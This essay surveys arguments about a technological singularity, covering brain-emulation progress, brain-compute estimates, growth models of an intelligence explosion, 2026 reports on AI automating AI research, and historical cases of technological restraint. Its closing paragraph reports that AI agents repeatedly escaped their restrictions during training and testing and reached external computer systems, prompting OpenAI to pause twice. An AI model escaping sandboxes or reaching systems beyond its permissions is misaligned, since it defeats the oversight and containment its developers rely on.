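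86 billion × 3.5 hours ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ hours

or about 150 million working years. People could not do this, so software will have to. It has already helped a great deal. In 2018 reconstructing a fly neuron took a person about 11 hours on average, and by the time of FlyWire, proofreading one took 19 minutes.

Recording may be the harder problem, because better software can't solve it. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the top millimetre or so. The record in mice is about a million neurons at once. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons as they could 25 years ago, a doubling roughly every four years. Even if that continued, it would take another 60 years or so to get from a million to the 86 billion in a human brain. They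 don't expect it to continue, and think researchers will instead have to learn from small animals how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives the main barrier to emulating a brain as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. Lu and colleagues have simulated a network of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. But no wiring map of the human brain exists, so they had to fill in the connections from the statistics of brain scans.

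### Why matching the brain's speed isn't enough

Forecasts of a singularity have often started from the brain's computing power. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he multiplied. Kurzweil's 2001 essay counts connections instead:

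10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶

Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods assumes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. He thought 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

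| Estimate | How it works | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Scales up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Counts connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Counts signals across synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for a mouse neuron, times 86 billion | Adds up simulated neurons | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

These estimates agree better than one might expect, but they all depend on the assumption that the details they leave out don't matter. If single neurons do far more than people generally believe, as a minority at Vinge's workshop suspected, the estimates could all be too low.

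Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power could show only when hardware would no longer be the obstacle. An IBM supercomputer passed Moravec's figure in 2005 but was no more intelligent than the machine it replaced. Carlsmith's own figure assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of o1's training compute is 40 times as much, yet o1 could not do many jobs that a thirty-year-old could. Its developers may have used compute inefficiently, or people may inherit through evolution much of what o1 had to learn. But Carlsmith's range is wide enough that the brain's total could also be larger than o1's.

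### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that brain research is slowed by a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further, so understanding does not grow exponentially the way computing power does. Allen and Greaves thought that software with human-level intelligence would first require a scientific understanding of how people think. Allen supported brain research and had founded the Allen Institute in 2003.

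Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the “singularity”*, makes much the same argument with an analogy. Spacecraft improved quickly in the twentieth century, but astronomers meanwhile found that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so its edge seemed further away than before. Similarly, engineers will soon be able to put as many transistors on a chip as there are neurons in a brain, but neuroscientists now know that a neuron does far more than a transistor.

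Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome. The genome has three billion letters of DNA, which at two bits each come to about 750 million bytes. Much of that is repetition, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes. About half of that would be for the brain, which would make the brain's design no bigger than many ordinary programs.

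Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes limits the size of the recipe for a brain, though even a short recipe can be very hard to find. It doesn't limit the size of a description of the adult brain. If a brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections and each takes one byte to describe, that description is at least four million times as long as the recipe. The additional information comes from growth and experience.

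Still, machine learning works in a rather similar way. The code that trains a language model is short compared with the billions of weights it produces, and developers wrote the code without understanding the weights. Allen and Greaves were probably right about the brain, as the worm suggests, but wrong that AI had to wait until we understood it. Loeb allowed for something like this, since he expected even networks of simple 1950s-style neurons to wipe out whole professions.

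In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They treated the chip as a brain whose behaviour was playing Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, disabling some of them stopped only one of the games. Such a transistor does only a small step that the other games happen not to use, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it is specialised for Donkey Kong, for example. The other standard methods they tried also found patterns, but none revealed how the chip works.

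This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand the brain first and then build AI, but it is more encouraging for emulation. Jonas and Kording used a simulation built by enthusiasts who had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, much as one traces a connectome, and it ran the games correctly. The enthusiasts could build it because they already knew how a transistor behaves. Biologists don't have equivalent knowledge of neurons. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) want to start collecting it for every neuron in the worm.

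An older objection goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. Given a sixteen-digit number, it answered with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict new ones. Trying every possible number would take

10¹⁶ × 2 seconds ≈ 630 million years

The argument now known as Turing's wager is that if people can't work out a small program by watching it, they won't work out a brain either. In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Andrew Thwaites and colleagues (2017) think claims to have nearly beaten the wager with brain imaging are unjustified.

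The wager is strongest against attempts to reconstruct a mind from its behaviour alone, such as from a diary, and weaker when researchers can examine the machine's parts. It doesn't apply to AI in general. In the same paper, Turing suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, which requires no model of anybody's brain.

### One advocate's promise

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that his team could do it in ten years. His Blue Brain Project in Switzerland was already modelling a small piece of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Commission chose his much larger Human Brain Project as one of its two flagship programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years.

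Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project the following year, complaining that its aims were too narrow and its management poor. Early in 2015 its board voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee that Markram led. The project ran until 2023 and spent about 600 million euros. It produced brain atlases, computing tools and a good deal of ordinary research, but it did not simulate a human brain.

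Markram's team kept to the original plan. Their largest recent model covers 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, about 0.005% of the number in a human brain. They had no wiring map, so they placed model neurons at realistic densities, joined those that came close enough to touch, and removed connections until the totals looked right. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist, has objected that a brain built this way is realistic only in a statistical sense.

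The episode is a fair test of how much one advocate can do. Markram had a large effect on both where the money went and what the project aimed to do. Without him, the Commission would have funded another finalist, probably outside neuroscience, and the project turned to other work once he lost control. But he could not bring forward a result whose prerequisites were missing. In 2009 nobody had mapped even a fly's brain, and neither persuasion nor supercomputing could make up for that.

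### A second route, or a customer

Brain research now gets more from AI than it contributes to it. In *5 amazing visuals*, Januszewski and Jain credit AI with letting their field scale up its brain maps exponentially. They work at Google, which supplies the software, but the labour needed to map each neuron has fallen, which supports their claim. AI methods also predict neuron activity better than most models that biologists build by hand.

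How soon emulation could become a real alternative depends heavily on how fast this help improves. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in 1986 and costs roughly $100 now, so the price has halved about every five years. At that pace it would reach $1 in about 2060, and a human map would then cost $86 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* forecasts about $1 by 2030, a hundredfold fall in five years. That isn't impossible if software takes over the proofreading, but it would be a sharp break with the trend. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse within two years looks much less likely, since nobody has mapped more than a fraction of a percent of a mouse's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task" and supports trying.

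The field is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and think that any one of them can change the field's course by joining or leaving. They have a reason to say this, since they hope to attract recruits, but it is plausible in so small a field. Funding is fragile too. A $33 million project to map part of the mouse hippocampus apparently lost its US government support in 2025, when priorities changed, and had to look elsewhere. According to The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), American cuts threaten many other programmes.

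Premise 2, that enough people can take the next step, is therefore much weaker for emulation than for AI. Individuals probably matter more to progress in emulation than anywhere else on the way to human-level AI, but AI is so far ahead of emulation that the outcome depends less on them.

Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible in principle, and nothing in the work on flies or mice contradicts his argument. Emulation could also serve as a backup if AI stalled because nobody could find the right methods, since researchers could still try to copy a system that already works. It would be a poor backup against a shortage of chips, which would hold up both routes. Most likely, AI researchers will either reach human-level AI long before anyone can scan a human brain, or fail for reasons that leave neuroscientists with decades of work to do.

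## Would human-level AI set off runaway progress?

If a machine can do everything an AI researcher does, the company that owns it can set thousands of copies to work on its successor. According to Premise 4, progress would then speed up sharply. Whether progress speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ideas to find.

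### A race between two effects

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with imaginary machines that write research papers. One machine writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two machines. Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this second pattern continued for ever, all the doublings together would take 8 months, after which the software would be infinitely efficient.

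Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Economists write the same race as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and S the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort increases.

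While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies expand. If AI does it on a fixed number of chips, S grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research,

r = λ / β

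exceed 1. Here are two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year:

| | β = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | β = 0.75, so r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 31 months |
| All ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

The first case is technically an explosion, since efficiency would become infinite after about 15 years if nothing else intervened, but it would not feel like one for quite a while. The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, even the case that fizzles would complete all ten doublings in less than 17 months.

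### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before machines take over, because it is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If both have grown steadily, r is simply one growth rate divided by the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so

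r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Simple division can give a misleading value of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, fits the growth equation to data from several kinds of software. The best data come from computer chess, where simple division probably overstates r by a good deal. Ho and Parker Whitfill later made estimates for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

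| Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (a standard planning method) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Language models, Tadepalli | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but five of the seven ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill think the existing estimates rest on weak data and on models that leave out too much, and they would like AI companies to run experiments. One reader of their post doubted that this was the right approach either, and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data.

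Another problem is that the estimates mostly track how little computing power developers need to train a model to a fixed standard, while an explosion depends on how much research the resulting models can do. Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to convert one into the other in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because a company can use the computing power it saves to train a more capable model. They raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because developers could no longer pick up the easy gains that appear at each new scale. They subtract another 0.5 because returns will probably worsen before full automation arrives, which leaves 1.2.

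These five adjustments are all reasonable, but each is larger than the difference between the final answer and 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which fairly reflects this uncertainty.

### Chips for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so research needs chips as well as thought. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as much labour and no more chips, its progress would depend on how well labour can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their standard formula, with equal weight on labour and chips, the results are very different:

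| σ | Effect of 100 times the labour on research effort | Most that any amount of labour could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold | No limit |
| 1 | 10-fold | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and hardly anybody believes they do.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes, with σ at about 2.6.

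But the companies' best models were growing too. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model, each experiment needed more compute as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without extra chips. They do not claim to know which version is right.

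The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which is very different from the split Whitfill and Wu used.

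Eth and Davidson expect AI to find ways round the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training, so the same chips can run more experiments. That holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not for experiments that must keep up with the best model, because better algorithms improve that model by the same proportion. Training a new generation of models also takes months, though better algorithms would shorten this.

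Another difficulty comes from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. If most good ideas are like that, researchers with fixed hardware would soon run out of ideas that help at the scale they have. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until somebody buys more chips. In reality, companies would probably keep buying them. An explosion that needs new chips would be slower than one that needs only software, and the people who make and pay for the chips could slow it further.

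### Automating one task at a time

In the growth equation, machines take over research from people all at once, whereas companies automate it piece by piece. Tadepalli's model allows for this by separating capability, which improves when AI takes over more research tasks, from efficiency, which improves when AI does more work per chip on the tasks it already has. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, so the model has two versions of r, and both must exceed 1.

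To estimate the returns to capability, he used the tasks on which METR measures time horizons. He calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and in 49% of the draws both returns exceeded 1. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the distributions to cover the published evidence, and that evidence is poor.

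Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model. However, the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. It also assumes that an AI company's work resembles METR's tasks, but AI systems do considerably worse on ordinary work than on those tasks.

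Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. They assume that r is 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort eventually doubles software efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain must double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

They then compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If so, each point added

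4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This is below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

Their conclusion could be wrong in either direction. They think the engineers overestimated their gains, and with a twofold gain the figure would be only about 4%. Labour is also only part of research effort. But if r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, which 9% would exceed. An average over 16 points may also hide a rise towards the end, because the latest models are much more useful to researchers than those of early 2025.

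AI may also speed up some parts of research and not others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to the cheaper process barely reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, mostly in work that a computer can check. They also think AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work. That would be a narrow intelligence explosion, but it might not produce a technological singularity, which requires technical progress in general to outpace people.

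### How far an explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden also ask how long an explosion would last. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software would then improve about eight times as fast as before if the company added no chips for experiments. After that, r would fall as software approached its limits, which they place between 6 and 16 factors of ten away.

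They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes, among other things, that nobody stops to check that the new systems are safe or to work out how they function.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported.

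Thorstad first argues that the singularity hypothesis needs unusually good evidence, because intelligence that grows faster and faster until it exceeds the average person's by orders of magnitude would be extraordinary. He adds that most of what we know about growth counts against it. Ideas get harder to find, as they did for chip makers. A process with many steps can go only a little faster if one step does not speed up. Physical limits eventually stop any growth. And in fields such as chess, programs have tended to improve by steady steps while the computing power behind them multiplied. Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom, the leading philosophical defenders of the hypothesis, do not give enough evidence to outweigh this.

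Defenders can reply that their growth models already include the first point. Ideas get harder to find in both Eth and Davidson's explosion scenario and their fizzle scenario, so Thorstad would need to show that β exceeds λ, not just that it is positive. The evidence on chip makers also weakens the defenders' case less than it appears to, because research seems to have given better returns in AI software than in most technologies.

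The chess example has the same problem with units, because a rating that rises in steady steps could correspond to research output that doubles with each step. Eth and Davidson avoid this by counting any improvement as a doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. The definition is sensible, but nobody has good measurements that fit it. Davidson and Houlden's conversion rate, which took r from 1.4 to 2.8, came from small experiments and from studies of how much productivity varies between people.

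So Thorstad is largely right that the support for an explosion is weak. But the evidence that r is below 1 is no stronger, so we can't conclude that an explosion is very unlikely. He also argues against a stronger claim than premise 4. Three years of progress in one year would be a sharp acceleration even if the resulting machines were not orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

A sharp acceleration doesn't have to come from software alone. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy in which AI can do most human work. People can't double the human workforce quickly, but they could build more chips and run more AI workers, which would help to produce more chips. This loop works even if r is below 1, though the time needed to build factories and power stations limits its speed. Erdil and Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, think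 economic growth could plausibly become about ten times faster, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. They examine nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and find that none rules out such growth, but that high confidence in it would be a mistake.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI was already contributing to AI research in 2025. For example, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%. AI companies made much larger claims in 2026.

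In September Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Tadepalli describes the index behind these figures, Anthropic sorts the work into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check how it classified a particular task.

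Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude had removed 26% of the staff's work completely, and had done nothing else, they would have got through the rest

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. Even the fourfold gain that its engineers reported might not double the pace. With half the weight on labour and half on experiments, as in Davidson and Houlden's central case, staff who think and work four times as fast would double it. A gain equivalent to hiring four times as many people would raise it by only about 50%, because of duplicated work.

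Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures from the companies, which are impressive but hard to interpret. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code isn't necessarily more progress, especially since AI tends to write long-winded code. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. This is perhaps more significant, since judgment is what people most often expect AI to lack. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

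On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Human interns need help too, but an intern who needs it that often does little to reduce a company's dependence on its staff.

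Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that if AI were already speeding up its own development, the results should show it, and he reads OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI more recently estimated that success on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March, which is hard to call flat. But this isn't evidence of an explosion, because each round of improvement would have to be faster than the last, and two data points can't show that. Some of the gain may also come from extra chips and staff.

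The most direct independent test came in July. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested. Still, the result fits the companies' own figures, which show AI doing a growing share of the work while people decide what is worth doing and whether it succeeded.

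This evidence suggests that AI noticeably sped up AI research in 2026, and that the research still required people and a growing supply of chips. We can infer less from it about human-level AI, which by definition would not need the people.

### Who would still matter

Growth models usually treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He thinks this is implausible. If he is right, estimates of r based on counting staff may overlook how much the best researchers contributed, and many mediocre AI systems doing research may achieve less than the models suggest.

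Once AI can do a researcher's whole job, that researcher becomes easy to replace, almost by definition. A company can start another copy of a model in minutes, and the model keeps its skills when the people who trained it leave. When star scientists died, their co-authors lost a source of ideas that they never fully replaced. Researchers who work mainly with AI would be less exposed to such a loss, and fewer steps in research would have to wait for any particular person.

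Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so a million of them could all overlook an idea that independent people might find. They might count as a single team for the purposes of multiple discovery. Someone with an unfashionable idea could therefore still make a difference if somebody gave them the chips to test it.

The people who control the chips would probably have more influence than they do now. In a company with a thousand equally good researchers, one resignation removes 0.1% of the effort. If AI does the research, an executive can halve the effort on a project by moving half its chips to another, and there may be no staff who could stop the move by refusing. Governments that license data centres and investors who pay for them would have similar influence.

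Small leads could also become more important. If progress tripled in speed, a four-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace. The leader could widen the gap by keeping its best model for its own research, so that rivals could not learn from the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with only slightly different technical skills might end up with very unequal power.

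None of this makes any one executive necessary, because another company with enough chips could go ahead instead. But spending six months checking a new system before letting it design its successor could determine whether anyone understands that successor. An executive whose rivals are four months behind would expect to lose the lead by waiting that long.

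## Can people acting together stop or slow it?

If all the leading AI companies waited six months at the same time, none would lose its lead to another. Such an agreement is quite different from one person's absence, because the people who could do the work instead have agreed not to. By contrast, when star scientists died, outsiders moved into their subfields, and when researchers left OpenAI, their colleagues carried on.

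In the earlier example of ten independent teams, each with a 10% chance of success a year, losing one team adds only about five weeks to the average wait. If nine of the ten agree to stop, the wait grows from about 1.5 years to ten, and if all ten stop, nobody finds the solution. An agreement can cause a long delay even if it doesn't cover everyone. But the one team outside it goes from a one-in-ten chance of being first to a certainty, so each team has a reason to keep working while the others stop. The remaining team could also hire people from the teams that stopped, which would shorten the delay.

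Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. The physicists later found a better arrangement, in which a journal would check a result and record who had it first, but hold back the details. This made it easier for everyone to keep quiet, because nobody lost credit by doing so. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests copying this arrangement for AI.

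### What people have held back from

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* searches for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but chose not to pursue it because it would harm others. This strict definition excludes people who held back for fear of being hurt themselves. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, gives a looser list of valuable technologies that she thinks people have drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list also includes fracking and genetically modified food, which are now common in the United States, so it is better evidence that people can slow a technology than that they can stop one.

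Past attempts at restraint differ in how large an advantage people would have given up, how good the substitutes were, and how easily others could check compliance.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow to arrive | Good | Hard | No confirmed birth |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Good | Easy | Some countries stopped, others kept building |
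| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, for some | Fairly easy, with some failures | Nine countries have them |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Other weapons | Very hard | A treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| British industrial machinery | Large | Poor | Hard | The export ban failed |
| Strong encryption | Large | Poor | Almost impossible | The US export limits failed |

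Human cloning is the clearest example of successful restraint. Scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic changes to children, even without an explicit agreement. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample. They are probably right that it was much easier to resist because its benefits would take a long time to arrive.

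They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because no other weapon was nearly as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. But only nine of about 190 countries have them today, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Some countries that could have built a bomb, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection instead, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. International inspectors helped, although they missed a secret Iraqi programme before 1991.

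One developer might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, so the first atomic bomb is a better comparison for a singularity than the tenth. The United States had a bomb by 1945 and the Soviet Union by 1949. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that somebody will build a technology that offers a decisive advantage. But no treaty banned the bomb at the time, so it isn't an example of a ban that failed.

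The ban on biological weapons shows that a country can break an agreement when nobody can check. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and an international treaty took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Most other countries seem to have kept to the treaty, though Grace allows that this may be because such weapons are not very useful.

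The two export bans that Barnett and colleagues cite are weaker evidence than they seem. In each case one country was trying to keep an advantage from others who had not agreed to give it up. Samuel Slater learned how English cotton-spinning machines worked, emigrated in 1789 and built them from memory in Rhode Island. Two centuries later, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread across the internet while the US government still classed strong encryption as a munition. These cases show that it is hard to contain something people can memorize or copy for free. But we can learn little from them about what happens when all the countries that want a technology have agreed to do without it.

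The advantage from AI could be very large, and substitutes, such as narrower tools that assist workers, might not be nearly as good. A trained model, like PGP, is a file that anyone can copy. But training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a nuclear reactor. Their chips also depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML, that even China has not managed to replace. An agreement to stop or slow AI would therefore need fairly few companies and governments, at least for now.

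Algorithmic progress would make an agreement harder to enforce over time. If methods became 2.8 times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 600 in five years:

100,000 / 2.8⁵ ≈ 580

An agreement would probably last longer than this suggests, because methods have improved much less for small training runs than for large ones, and a ban on large experiments would also slow the search for better methods.

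### Whether restraint only delays

Barnett and colleagues argue that bans "will only delay the inevitable". Nobody could refute this claim unless it had a time limit, because any technology that people are still holding back from might be developed later. They say that one generation without human cloning proves rather little. They also concede that it may be possible to delay or regulate a powerful technology.

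This is a large concession, because a joint decision that delayed human-level AI by twenty years would make far more difference than almost any individual could. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as worthless, which she calls a bad mental habit.

A short delay can also change the form a technology takes. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and the work then resumed. The pause delayed some experiments by less than a year, but researchers did them with precautions that might otherwise have been missing.

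Barnett and colleagues' best argument is that AI would offer such quick and overwhelming advantages that nobody would hold back for long. Grace replies that economic forces are weaker than people think. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. She also argues that a machine likely to destroy the world, including its makers, offers them no advantage, so they would have no economic reason to build it, though someone might do so by mistake.

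This second argument works only if the people who would build the machine believe it is dangerous and can identify it in advance. Each earlier machine will probably have been useful, as Vinge pointed out, and the dangerous one may look like the next in the series. A company that doubts the danger will also see a large advantage in building it, where Grace sees none. But evidence changed some of these beliefs in 2026.

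### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company stopped. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, after AI agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions during training and testing and reached external computer systems.

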